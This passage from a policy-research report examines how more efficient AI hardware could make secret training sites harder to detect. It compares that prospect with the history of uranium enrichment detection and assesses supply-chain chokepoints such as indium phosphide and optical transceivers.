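Koopmanschap and Barten express the breaking point in H100-equivalents, but satellites detect cooling equipment, and how much of it a site needs depends on the power it uses. If the limit stays at 10 megawatts and hardware becomes ten times as efficient, a site just below the limit could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents. At a hundred times the efficiency, it could hold a million.

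Four of the treaty proposals in the comparison would ban training runs above a limit, which ranges from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach $10^{24}$ operations in 28 hours and $10^{27}$ in a little over three years. A search that finds only sites above 10 megawatts is therefore already too weak to enforce the strictest limit. It works much better against a run of $10^{27}$ operations, since few developers would spend more than three years on one. Hardware ten times as efficient would cut that run to 117 days, which could make it practical to do in secret, and hardware a hundred times as efficient would cut it to 12 days.

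### Finding sites in the three cases

Two examples show what the cases would mean for inspectors. The first is a site with 100,000 H100s, which needs about 130 megawatts. (Its servers can draw up to 128 megawatts before cooling, and scaling up Scher and Thiergart's figure for 5,000 chips gives 120 megawatts.) The second is a frontier site of 950 megawatts, about the size of the largest AI data centers in 2026.

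| Site with GPUs | Efficiency gain | Power with new hardware | Could inspectors find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 MW | Tenfold | 95 MW | Yes, in most cases |
| 130 MW | Tenfold | 13 MW | Probably, unless someone hid it |
| 950 MW | Hundredfold | 9.5 MW | Uncertain |
| 130 MW | Hundredfold | 1.3 MW | Not by its power or appearance |

In the inference-only case, training sites keep their GPU racks, so inspectors can find them as easily as before. To enforce rules on large-scale use of AI, inspectors would need another way to find the smaller sites that only run models.

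In the tenfold case, a frontier site would still need its own substation and a lot of cooling. It would be about the size of the data centers that Epoch AI finds harder to track, and less crowded racks might make it look like an ordinary data center. But construction and permits would reveal it in most countries. The 13-megawatt site is just above the limit in Clymer's test, and hundreds of other data centers are about as large, so inspectors would usually need a tip or a sales record to know which one to visit.

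According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace continues, growth could make up for a tenfold cut in power use in less than three years, though only at the leading sites.

Chip tracking could make up for much of this loss in the tenfold case. New hardware would start without millions of chips already in unknown hands, and its makers would still depend on leading-edge fabs. If governments tracked it from the first commercial shipments, they would have much less need to search for hidden sites.

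In the hundredfold case, even a copy of today's largest site would draw just under 10 megawatts, and the 1.3-megawatt site would look like a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Governments could no longer rely on power, heat or buildings to find secret training. They would have to depend on people who knew about it and on records of who had bought the chips. Those records would be harder to collect if the chips came from older fabs and new firms.

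## How uranium enrichment became harder to detect, and what replaced the lost signals

Very efficient hardware would make AI computing harder to detect, just as more efficient methods made uranium enrichment harder to detect. In 1945, enriching uranium for a bomb took one of the largest factories in the world and more electricity than a major city used. By the 1960s, engineers could do it in an ordinary-looking building with a diesel generator. Governments kept trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they had to rely on other evidence, and building a system to collect it took decades and several failures.

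### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the lighter isotope (version of the atom) that fuels most reactors and some bombs. Enrichment raises that share. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons use at least 90 percent. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so plants have to use their mass difference of about 1 percent to separate them.

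The industry measures this effort in separative work units, or SWU. A plant takes in $F$ kilograms of uranium as feed and splits it into $P$ kilograms of enriched product and $W$ kilograms of depleted waste, known as tails. If $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$ are the shares of U-235 in the three, the separative work is

$$\Delta U = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

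*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives this formula. With tails of 0.3 percent, making 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 SWU.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, counts 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one weapon, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). That amount is contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce. Some critics think half as much material or less would be enough, so 5,000 SWU is a fairly generous estimate of the work needed per weapon.

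Separative work is not energy. How much electricity a plant needs for 5,000 SWU depends on its machines.

### Why diffusion plants were so large

In gaseous diffusion, compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas against a porous barrier. Molecules with U-235 move slightly faster and get through slightly more often. One pass raises the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by a factor of at most 1.004. To get from natural uranium to 90 percent, a plant has to raise that ratio about 1,250-fold, which takes at least

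$$n = \frac{\ln 1250}{\ln 1.004} \approx 1{,}790$$

stages, one after another. Real plants need more, since the World Nuclear Association puts the number at about 1,400 for reactor fuel alone. Every stage has its own compressor, barrier and heat exchanger.

A gas centrifuge spins the same gas in a tall cylinder whose wall moves at 400 to 500 meters per second. The heavier molecules collect near the wall. One machine raises the ratio by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.3, the formula gives 27 stages, while Wood and colleagues give 30 to 40 for first-generation machines.

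The World Nuclear Association gives 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and 40 to 50 for modern centrifuges. ENEA, Italy's energy research agency, has the same range for diffusion and 50 to 60 for centrifuges. A year has 8,760 hours, so a plant that makes one weapon's uranium in a year needs a continuous supply of

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 2{,}400}{8{,}760} \approx 1{,}370 \text{ kW} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{5{,}000 \times 50}{8{,}760} \approx 29 \text{ kW},$$

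that is, 1.4 megawatts with diffusion and under 30 kilowatts with centrifuges. ENEA's upper figure would make it 34 kilowatts. A crude secret plant might use more. Wood and colleagues describe one that would fit into 500 square meters, and at the 160 watts per square meter they give for a typical centrifuge plant, it would draw 80 kilowatts. A single diesel generator can supply that.

In theory, a one-bomb diffusion plant would also have been fairly small. But it would have needed as many stages as a large plant enriching to the same level. With 1.4 megawatts divided among 1,790 stages, each would have used less than 800 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and the builder would still have had to make and connect 1,790 leakproof compressors and barriers. It made more sense to build large stages and produce uranium in bulk. Argentina did run a modest diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu, so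 not every plant had to be as big as the American ones.

Early enrichment plants were enormous. IEER (2005), an American research institute on energy and the environment, says the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was the largest industrial building in the world when it was built, and that the government chose the location partly for its electricity supply. The plant had 12,000 workers at its wartime peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). The centrifuge plant Kemp describes, which could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, would fit in a high-school cafeteria and might cost as little as \$20 million.

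A later French diffusion plant provides a check on the energy figures. It could produce 10.8 million SWU a year. At 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, that would take about 3 gigawatts. The World Nuclear Association says the plant used most of the output of four neighboring reactors, which together could supply 3.7 gigawatts.

Intelligence agencies could look for that much electricity use. According to a reply in the comments under Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), the CIA studied a photograph of an electrical station near Sverdlovsk that a Soviet magazine had published. Analysts matched the station's switchboard to known users of power, saw that a lot of power was going somewhere they could not identify, and eventually found a previously unknown diffusion plant.

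Centrifuges made infrared searches for enrichment plants nearly useless. Diffusion plants used about 10,000 watts per square meter, but the centrifuge plant uses only 160, about as much as a restaurant kitchen or cafeteria, so infrared images cannot distinguish it from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt GPU site uses 5,000 watts per square meter, which is much closer to a diffusion plant. If the same building needed only a hundredth of the power, it would use 50 watts per square meter, less than the centrifuge plant.

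### How centrifuges spread

American scientists had tried centrifuges before diffusion succeeded. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated isotopes with one in 1934, and in 1941 the US bomb program gave his work nearly four times as much money as it gave diffusion. But he could not make the machines reliable, and the program dropped them in 1944.

Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck solved the problem while prisoners in the Soviet Union. As Wellerstein explains, they spun the rotor on the tip of a needle, gave it loose bearings so it could balance itself, and drove it with a magnetic field. None of this required new materials or science. Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 and showed his design to engineers in Europe and the United States. The University of Virginia's reports on it seem to have been unclassified. The US government tried to make the technology secret in 1960, but by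 then engineers abroad had it.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he copied Urenco's designs and used them and his European contacts to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. He later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Iraq turned down his offer because it feared a sting, and got help from several disaffected German engineers instead.

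Iran received its first centrifuge parts and drawings in 1987 and kept its program secret for more than 15 years. An Iranian opposition group exposed the site at Natanz in August 2002, and Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants there. In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site, and Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently after learning that it had been discovered. As far as the public record shows, nobody discovered Natanz or Fordow by its electricity use or heat.

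### What took the place of power and size

A large power demand had not always been enough to expose a secret program either. Iraq's program in the 1980s relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses about ten times as much energy as diffusion. At that rate, a plant enriching enough uranium for one weapon a year would need about 14 megawatts. Iraq still came close to making a weapon, because the IAEA's inspection agreements covered only the nuclear sites a country had declared. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly but had no good way to look elsewhere.

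Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, an agreement whose standard text dates from 1997. A country that accepts it must tell the IAEA about more of its nuclear activities, including centrifuge manufacturing, and inspectors can ask to visit almost any location. At a suspicious site, they can wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of nuclear material. Over half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members without nuclear weapons have accepted the protocol, but the treaty does not require it. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and followed its terms voluntarily for a while, but never ratified it.

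Environmental sampling works well at close range. At Natanz, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. But Wood and colleagues say that nobody can detect a centrifuge plant's emissions from more than a few kilometers away, because most of its pipes operate below atmospheric pressure and leak very little. Inspectors therefore need other information to decide where to take samples.

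Trade is one such source. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, lists nuclear equipment and ordinary industrial goods that a nuclear program could use, and its members require licenses to export them. A Security Council resolution also requires all countries to have export controls. Intelligence agencies watch for suspicious purchases, and shipping documents can show that a country lied about what it bought something for. For example, Syria said it had bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA cited this discrepancy when it concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

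Most leads on secret sites still come from people and intelligence agencies. Baker finds that the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared sites and depends on voluntary tips from national agencies, which use spies, satellite images and trade data. IAEA inspectors are useful because other countries trust their findings more than an accusation from a rival government.

According to Baker, this stronger system has had no known major failures, whereas the earlier one repeatedly missed undeclared sites. That is encouraging, but the record would not include a secret plant that nobody has found. The system also has little experience with countries that refuse its broader inspections, and those countries are the most likely to have something to hide.

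### Kemp's argument and the replies to it

Export lists and procurement tracking help only if a country has to buy what it needs. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every country can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge programs in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies.

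Kemp's central point, as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), is that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while countries' own abilities grew. By the 1980s, ordinary tools were enough for a design that had required state-of-the-art ones in the 1950s. Nextgov reports that Kemp found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with very few technical and human resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says a country still has to be able to run a research program, which Libya and possibly Iraq could not do well. He would put more effort into reducing countries' desire for nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and making the weapons less prestigious.

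Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees. His *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* stresses that Kemp does not want to abolish controls. Controls force a country to develop centrifuges itself and spend time on troubleshooting, and they can keep it from building high-performance machines. That last effect matters a good deal for detection, because a country with less productive machines has far more parts to buy or make. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Urenco's early centrifuges produced 1 SWU a year or less, and that by 2004 its best ones produced almost 100. Making enough material for one weapon a year takes at least 5,000 of the early machines or about 50 of the best.

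Other evidence points the opposite way from Kemp's. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation in a US Energy Department archive, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea couldn't make centrifuges themselves and relied on foreign suppliers. If so, export controls were relevant to the countries that worried governments most, although all four still obtained equipment or help. Both accounts could be true. A country that could build centrifuges on its own in ten years might still buy them to save time, and investigators could then look for those purchases.

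The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis has another explanation for why Khan's customers stayed hidden so long. At a Wilson Center event, he argued that until the mid-1990s most Western experts thought centrifuges were too complex for such countries, and that the nonproliferation system as a whole had not failed. On his account, the agencies missed evidence because they did not expect to find it. A regulator would risk the same mistake by taking today's small photonic experiments as proof that nobody could train a large model on such hardware.

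### How far the comparison with AI holds

In an appendix to their paper, Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges and data centers to enrichment plants. Both kinds of site are expensive and have peaceful and harmful uses, and a government could track the equipment for either from the factory to its final location. The table compares the evidence that replaced power use and plant size as signs of enrichment with the evidence inspectors could use for AI.

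| Evidence | Uranium enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment purchases | Export lists cover centrifuge parts and materials | Possible for chips, if the lists cover new kinds |
| Feed material | About 6 tonnes of natural uranium per weapon | None, because anyone can copy data |
| Physical traces | Particles can remain after the equipment has gone | No equivalent once the chips have gone |
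| Inspections on request | The Additional Protocol, where a country accepts it | No treaty provides for them yet |
| Human sources | Defectors, employees, spies | The same, though small sites have fewer employees |

AI has an advantage in the first row. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips have only one. But this advantage depends on who makes the chips. New hardware made in older factories would bring AI closer to the case of centrifuges, which, by Kemp's account, a country can make with ordinary industrial tools.

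Even a country that builds its own centrifuges has to find uranium and turn it into gas, which is why Wood and colleagues recommend tracking uranium hexafluoride from the plants that make it. AI development has no equivalent material, so governments that lose track of the chips cannot track the material instead.

The difference in the third row limits what inspectors could prove. A few particles at an empty site can show that someone enriched uranium there and to what level. An empty data hall may still have heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but these cannot show which model its owner trained. Border guards also cannot detect a shipment of chips by its radiation, as they sometimes can with nuclear material.

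The biggest difference is that a finished AI model can be copied, whereas a stolen bomb design is of little use without enriched uranium. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Whoever copies it can skip training and needs only enough chips to run it. Even a perfect system for finding training sites would not help against such a copy, so Sastry and colleagues stress cybersecurity and want controls in place before dangerous models become widely available.

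Finding an enrichment plant, like finding a data center, doesn't reveal what its owner will do with it. A year's fuel for a large reactor takes about 140,000 SWU, enough for 28 weapons at 5,000 SWU each, and Wood and colleagues say that a plant making reactor fuel could switch to weapons uranium within days. But uranium has fewer uses than an AI model. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 percent has good reason to suspect a weapon, while the same AI model may help both a biologist and a terrorist.

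Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI treaties. He thinks the foreseeable problems would, with preparation, be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have managed. For example, nearly all countries disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By his rough estimate, inspecting AI data centers would cost about as much as, or less than, the inspections countries accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA spent about \$150 million on verification in 2022.

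But his optimism depends on conditions that may not hold if the hardware changes. He considers only training on large numbers of specialized chips and assumes that the most advanced chips contain mechanisms for checking how people use them. In his cost estimate, he also assumes that ordinary chips provide no loophole. If developers could train on new hardware without such mechanisms, inspectors would have to cover more sites and would learn less at each one.

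Baker's advice on timing is sounder. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so he recommends starting with a limited system for AI whose powers governments can quickly extend. The US government recognized in 1960 that centrifuges could spread nuclear weapons, but the Additional Protocol came only 37 years later, after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. A new kind of AI chip could probably become common much faster than that.

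### Whether enrichment had a rebound

Leading AI developers may use efficiency gains for larger training runs, but a country that wants its first nuclear weapon has no reason to use them to enrich more uranium. It needs about 25 kilograms of U-235 however little electricity each separative work unit (SWU) takes, so it can use the full efficiency gain to cut its electricity use and build a small plant.

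The civilian industry also kept most of the electricity savings from centrifuges, because reactors need only a limited amount of fuel. The World Nuclear Association puts the world's enrichment capacity in 2022 at 61.5 million SWU a year, all of it in centrifuge plants. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, running all of these plants at full capacity would take about 350 megawatts, slightly more than xAI's Colossus drew in March 2025. A single large diffusion plant needed several times as much.

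Partly because enrichment became cheaper, plants began to extract more of the U-235 from their uranium, which offset a small part of the energy savings. Early plants often left 0.3 percent U-235 in the tails, while Russian plants now usually leave 0.1 percent. That saves ore but takes more separative work. By the SWU formula, a kilogram of 5 percent fuel takes 7.2 SWU with 0.3 percent tails and 12.0 SWU with 0.1 percent tails. The energy for that kilogram still falls from about 17,300 kilowatt-hours, at 2,400 per SWU, to 600, at 50 per SWU. Plants also do the extra work because stopping and restarting centrifuges is costly, which leads operators to keep them running even when demand for fuel is low.

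During the Cold War arms race, the United States kept enriching uranium for weapons long after it had enough for one bomb, and by one estimate enrichment used 7 percent of the country's electricity at the peak. Leading AI developers are in a similar competition, but a developer that wants only one dangerous capability is more like a country seeking its first bomb, because it can stop when it has the model it wants.

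## Which supply-chain chokepoints would remain and which would be new

Governments that cannot find a training site by its power use can still track its chips, as long as the chips pass through a few suppliers. New hardware would still need some of today's suppliers, but it would also need others, several of which are in China.

### A test for chokepoints

An analyst can judge a possible chokepoint in four steps.

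1. List what goes into the hardware, including design software, manufacturing machines, materials, memory and packaging.
2. Count the suppliers of each input and find their market shares.
3. Estimate how long a buyer who lost access would need to find or build a substitute, and subtract the time the buyer could last on stockpiles.
4. Find out which government can give each supplier orders. The location of the factories matters here as well as the location of the headquarters.

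For the second step, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

where $s_i$ is each firm's share in percent. A monopoly scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

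To be useful for governing AI, an input needs both a high score and a supplier that can tell orders for AI hardware from other orders. A company that sells the same product to makers of phones, cars and AI chips can cut off all of them, but it cannot easily report which of its products ended up in an AI data center.

### Today's accelerators

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the market-concentration index for many steps in the AI supply chain. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 because only ASML makes the machines. Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory in one unit, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of it. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC with similar scale or yield. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips beside the processor, all comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It scores 4,174, about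 what a market split equally among 2.4 firms would score. The cloud companies that rent out the finished chips score only 1,410.

According to Scher and Thiergart, AI chips depend on fewer than 20 fabs. The governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have jurisdiction over most of these suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes these governments' cooperation on export controls to American alliances and a shared concern about China. It expects the supply chain to stay concentrated for the foreseeable future because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

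China is building its own supply chain, and its firms delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*. The count doesn't measure the chips' quality. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in EUV lithography and another that its recent chips approach parity with Western designs. He also cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation. If the model is right, a government that uses a chokepoint aggressively will lose it sooner.

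*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that monitoring start with HBM production, processor fabrication and every later step, from packaging to server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. For now, inspectors could recognize an AI chip by its large HBM capacity and its circuits for matrix multiplication, though the paper predicts that designs will change. A chip that computes inside its own memory might have no HBM, and a photonic chip multiplies with optical parts. Inspectors could miss both kinds of chip, even in a monitored factory, if they still relied on those two features.

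### Lasers and indium phosphide

A photonic accelerator would still depend on much of the existing supply chain, including converters and electronic memory, probably HBM if it trained large models. Its new dependencies would be lasers, detectors, modulators that encode numbers in the light, factories that make optical circuits, and packaging that joins the optical parts to ordinary electronics.

The best evidence on these inputs comes from optical transceivers, the modules that carry data between servers over fiber. A transceiver does no arithmetic, but it contains a laser, a modulator and a detector. Silicon tends to release energy as heat rather than light, as Quinn explains in *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*, so manufacturers make the lasers from indium phosphide. In some newer modules, the modulators and detectors sit on a silicon chip and several channels share one laser.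 These designs need no special modulator material, but the fast photonic device made of lithium niobate does, so an analyst assessing it would also have to count the makers of lithium niobate wafers.

Laser makers build on thin wafers of indium phosphide, called substrates. Chen and Mo (2026), in *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, report that AXT and Japan's Sumitomo Electric together make almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and that JX Advanced Metals makes about 10 percent. If the two leaders have equal shares, the index is about

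$$40^2 + 40^2 + 10^2 = 3{,}300,$$

or the same as three equal firms. A 50–30 split would raise it to 3,500, and the smaller makers could add at most another 100. The market is therefore highly concentrated, though less so than HBM on most plausible splits.

The index doesn't show which government has jurisdiction. AXT is an American company, but it makes most of its substrates in China and needs Chinese permits to export them. China has required these permits since February 2025, when it issued Announcement No. 10. *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the announcement covers indium phosphide, the chemicals used to grow layers of it, and the technology for producing it. AXT's Chinese subsidiary received its first permits only in June 2025. In May 2026, AXT still called permits its most significant challenge and had a large backlog of orders.

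The price of a six-inch wafer has risen 250 percent since the controls began, to \$5,000, and buyers still want more. This fits Akimitsu's argument that a chokepoint threatens buyers mainly through lost supply, not higher prices. A large increase in the price of a minor input may have little effect on a product's price, but a factory without wafers cannot make lasers. Lumentum, an American laser maker, has sold its entire output through 2028 despite quadrupling production.

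China had eased some substrate controls by late August 2026, but *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reported that the shortage remained severe and that buyers were reserving capacity years ahead. Three months later, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) reported that supply was still very tight.

### Whether indium phosphide could stop one developer

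These controls put pressure on an industry that makes millions of transceivers. A developer secretly building one photonic cluster would need far less material. Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second using 1.6 watts of light. Matching 10,000 H100s at peak speed would take about 151,000 such processors and 242,000 watts of light. Suppose that indium phosphide lasers supply the light, that each produces 0.1 watts, and that each takes up one square millimeter. The cluster would need 2.4 million lasers. A six-inch wafer has an area of about 17,700 square millimeters, so these would fit on

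$$\frac{2{,}400{,}000}{17{,}700} \approx 136$$

wafers, or 272 if half the lasers failed testing. At \$5,000 each, the wafers would cost about \$1.4 million.

The laser size and output are only plausible assumptions, and the real numbers could differ severalfold, but the developer would still need a tiny fraction of world production. The Chinese company Yunnan Germanium alone plans to expand to 450,000 wafers a year. Export controls on indium phosphide can therefore slow an entire industry without stopping a small, determined buyer. Regulators would learn more by tracking finished lasers and photonic processors, because a secret cluster would need millions of the lasers and hundreds of thousands of the processors.

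### Photonic factories and packaging

Some of today's chip manufacturers would probably make photonic chips as well. TSMC, Intel, Samsung and GlobalFoundries are all developing optical links for future processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*. The Nokia Bell Labs team that trained a photonic chip also used a standard commercial manufacturing process. Optical circuits don't need the finest patterns, so a manufacturer can make them without EUV machines.

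Chinese officials have noticed this. CHIPX, a pilot line in Wuxi and China's first dedicated photonic chip factory, began mass-producing six-inch photonic wafers in 2025. Shanghai opened a state laboratory for photonic computing in June 2026 with the photonic chip company Lightelligence. Another Chinese company, Prinano, claims to have made photonic chips across whole wafers by stamping the pattern instead of printing it with light, but it has not published the yield or volume figures that would show whether the method works commercially.

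None of these efforts has yet produced an accelerator that competes with GPUs. But they weaken today's strongest chokepoint, because denying China EUV machines would not stop it from making the optical part of a photonic accelerator. China could still lack good enough electronics for the rest of the accelerator.

Packaging may be harder to replace than fabrication. Chinese analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware argue that Western transceiver makers lack the packaging capacity, cleanrooms and scale to take over Chinese production within a few years. The analysts have an interest in that conclusion, but Counterpoint, a market research firm, also thinks replacement within two years would be very difficult.

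### How a chokepoint changes hands

Chinese companies together hold most of the transceiver market, but no single company does. Innolight earns 27 percent of all revenue from transceivers for data networks, and Eoptolink, also Chinese, ranks third. The American companies Coherent and Lumentum have 17 percent and about 6 percent. If no other firm is larger than Lumentum, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is between about 1,100 and 1,500, below the level that would concern a competition agency.

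The concentration index is higher when shares are added up by country. Chinese companies together have about 60 percent of revenue, and Coherent and Lumentum together have 23 percent, so the index for countries is at least $60^2 + 23^2 \approx 4{,}100$. Competition agencies look at firms because rival firms compete on price, but export controls apply to every firm in a country at once. The index for countries is therefore often more useful for the fourth step of the test.

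| Input | Index by firm | Equal-sized firms | Where the main suppliers produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 10,000 | 1 | Netherlands |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | Mainly South Korea |
| Indium phosphide substrates | At least about 3,300 | At most 3 | China, Japan |
| Optical transceivers | About 1,100–1,500 | 7 to 9 | Mainly China |

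The United States has been trying to reduce its dependence on these modules. On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorizes electronic equipment for sale, was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers, though models it had already approved could stay in use. Separate FCC rules that took effect in October cover parts from companies on its Covered List of security risks, but Quinn notes that the largest Chinese transceiver makers are not on that list. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) expected the FCC to add the whole product category to the list, as it did with power inverters. If the FCC follows that precedent, the ban could apply to all foreign-made transceivers except those from producers that get an exemption.

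The FCC had not adopted the ban by mid-November. The Standard's *Trump's China data center curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* reported that it was moving forward, though the administration could still shelve it. Company executives had told officials that they might need up to a decade to comply. Fusion Worldwide, a parts distributor, cites a Counterpoint estimate that Western suppliers could absorb the Chinese volume in 12 to 24 months. The executives were lobbying against the rule, so they had reason to give a long estimate. The two estimates may also cover different work, because buying Western modules is quicker than rebuilding the supply chain for their parts.

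Chinese and foreign companies depend on each other in that supply chain. Chinese companies assemble most of the modules, but they buy signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell and laser components from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. These laser makers in turn need indium phosphide, and China produces 70 percent of the world's indium. American companies warned officials that China might answer a transceiver ban by cutting off indium phosphide.

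The United States and its allies hold nearly every chokepoint in the GPU supply chain and can restrict China without its consent. If photonic accelerators had a supply chain like that of transceivers, each side could disrupt the other's production, but neither could decide alone who got the hardware. A treaty could still use these chokepoints to track chips, but it would need China as a member from the start, whereas today's export controls target China.

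### In-memory and neuromorphic chips

Analog in-memory and neuromorphic chips are closer to ordinary electronics, so less of their supply chain would change. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names the chip industry's main suppliers. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most commercial chip-design software. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA are leading makers of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect each layer of a chip. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major suppliers of silicon wafers. A new chip designer would still have to deal with many of these companies, even if it used an older fab.

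Most of these companies are American or Japanese, so the governments that control chip exports today would keep some leverage. But the companies also supply factories that make chips for cars and washing machines. The machines they sell can run for years, and the seller of an etching machine doesn't know whether a given wafer will become an AI accelerator. These chokepoints would therefore remain, but governments would find it hard to use them to restrict AI specifically.

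Memory and chip fabrication could move to other suppliers. A chip that stores its weights where it computes may not need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), at least for inference. Older production lines may also be able to make analog arrays, since the arrays' precision depends more on noise and drift in the cells than on transistor size. Training would give designers a reason to stay with existing suppliers, because the digital chips that compute the gradients benefit from the newest processes.

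Digital designs such as NorthPole also benefit from the newest fabs, which can fit more memory on each chip. If an older process fitted half as much, a trillion-parameter model would need 5,200 cards instead of 2,600, and twice as many links between them. A developer cut off from leading-edge fabs might accept the extra hardware, but one with a choice probably would not.

If designers did move to older fabs, monitoring factories would reveal much less. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab for frontier chips is too large and complex to build secretly today. They expect fab controls to weaken as dangerous models need less compute. New hardware could weaken them sooner, because its maker could use production time at a factory that openly makes other chips instead of building a secret fab. Inspectors would have to monitor far more than 20 factories and check which designs each one printed.

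### Young chokepoints and lasting ones

It would be a mistake for a regulator to build a rule around Lightmatter and Lightelligence, which have the best-known photonic processors. A new technology usually has few makers because it has few buyers, and more firms enter when demand grows. ASML is still the only seller of EUV machines even though customers have wanted them for years and can pay a great deal for them, so its monopoly has a different cause.

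An analyst can tell the two apart by watching what happens during a shortage. High prices for indium phosphide are already attracting new capacity. Yunnan Germanium's expansion costs about \$28 million, and a new plant usually takes two to three years. Coherent is doubling its wafer capacity in Texas in 2026 and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Suppose the three leading substrate makers end up with 25, 25 and 10 percent of the market and four newcomers have 10 percent each. The index would then be

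$$25^2 + 25^2 + 10^2 + 4 \times 10^2 = 1{,}750,$$

just under the US agencies' line. The shortage looks severe today, but it could give regulators no more than a few years of control.

China's position in the raw metal may last longer. Akimitsu compared mineral reserves, mining and refining, and found that reserves were the least concentrated and refining the most. Gallium is a common trace element in aluminum ores, yet its production has a concentration score close to 9,800 because nearly all of it takes place in China. Other countries could refine more if they paid for the plants. If the same is true of indium, China's share will fall only when someone decides a second source is worth the expense.

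*The Closing Window* (2026) calls the concentrated chip supply chain an asset that governments should preserve, and recommends letting manufacturing equipment spread only to places likely to accept future verification. That is sensible for EUV machines, but for photonic hardware it conflicts with current policy, since China and the United States both want more domestic production so that the other cannot cut them off. Regulators can still set up a registry of photonic chips, or require makers to report their customers, while the industry is young and has only a handful of firms to track.

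### Supply chains in the three cases

In the inference-only case, training would still depend on ASML, TSMC and the HBM makers, so governments could keep tracking and restricting training chips. They would have less control over who could run models. A country without EUV machines might make photonic or in-memory inference chips in its own fabs, and existing export controls would do little to limit how many it made.

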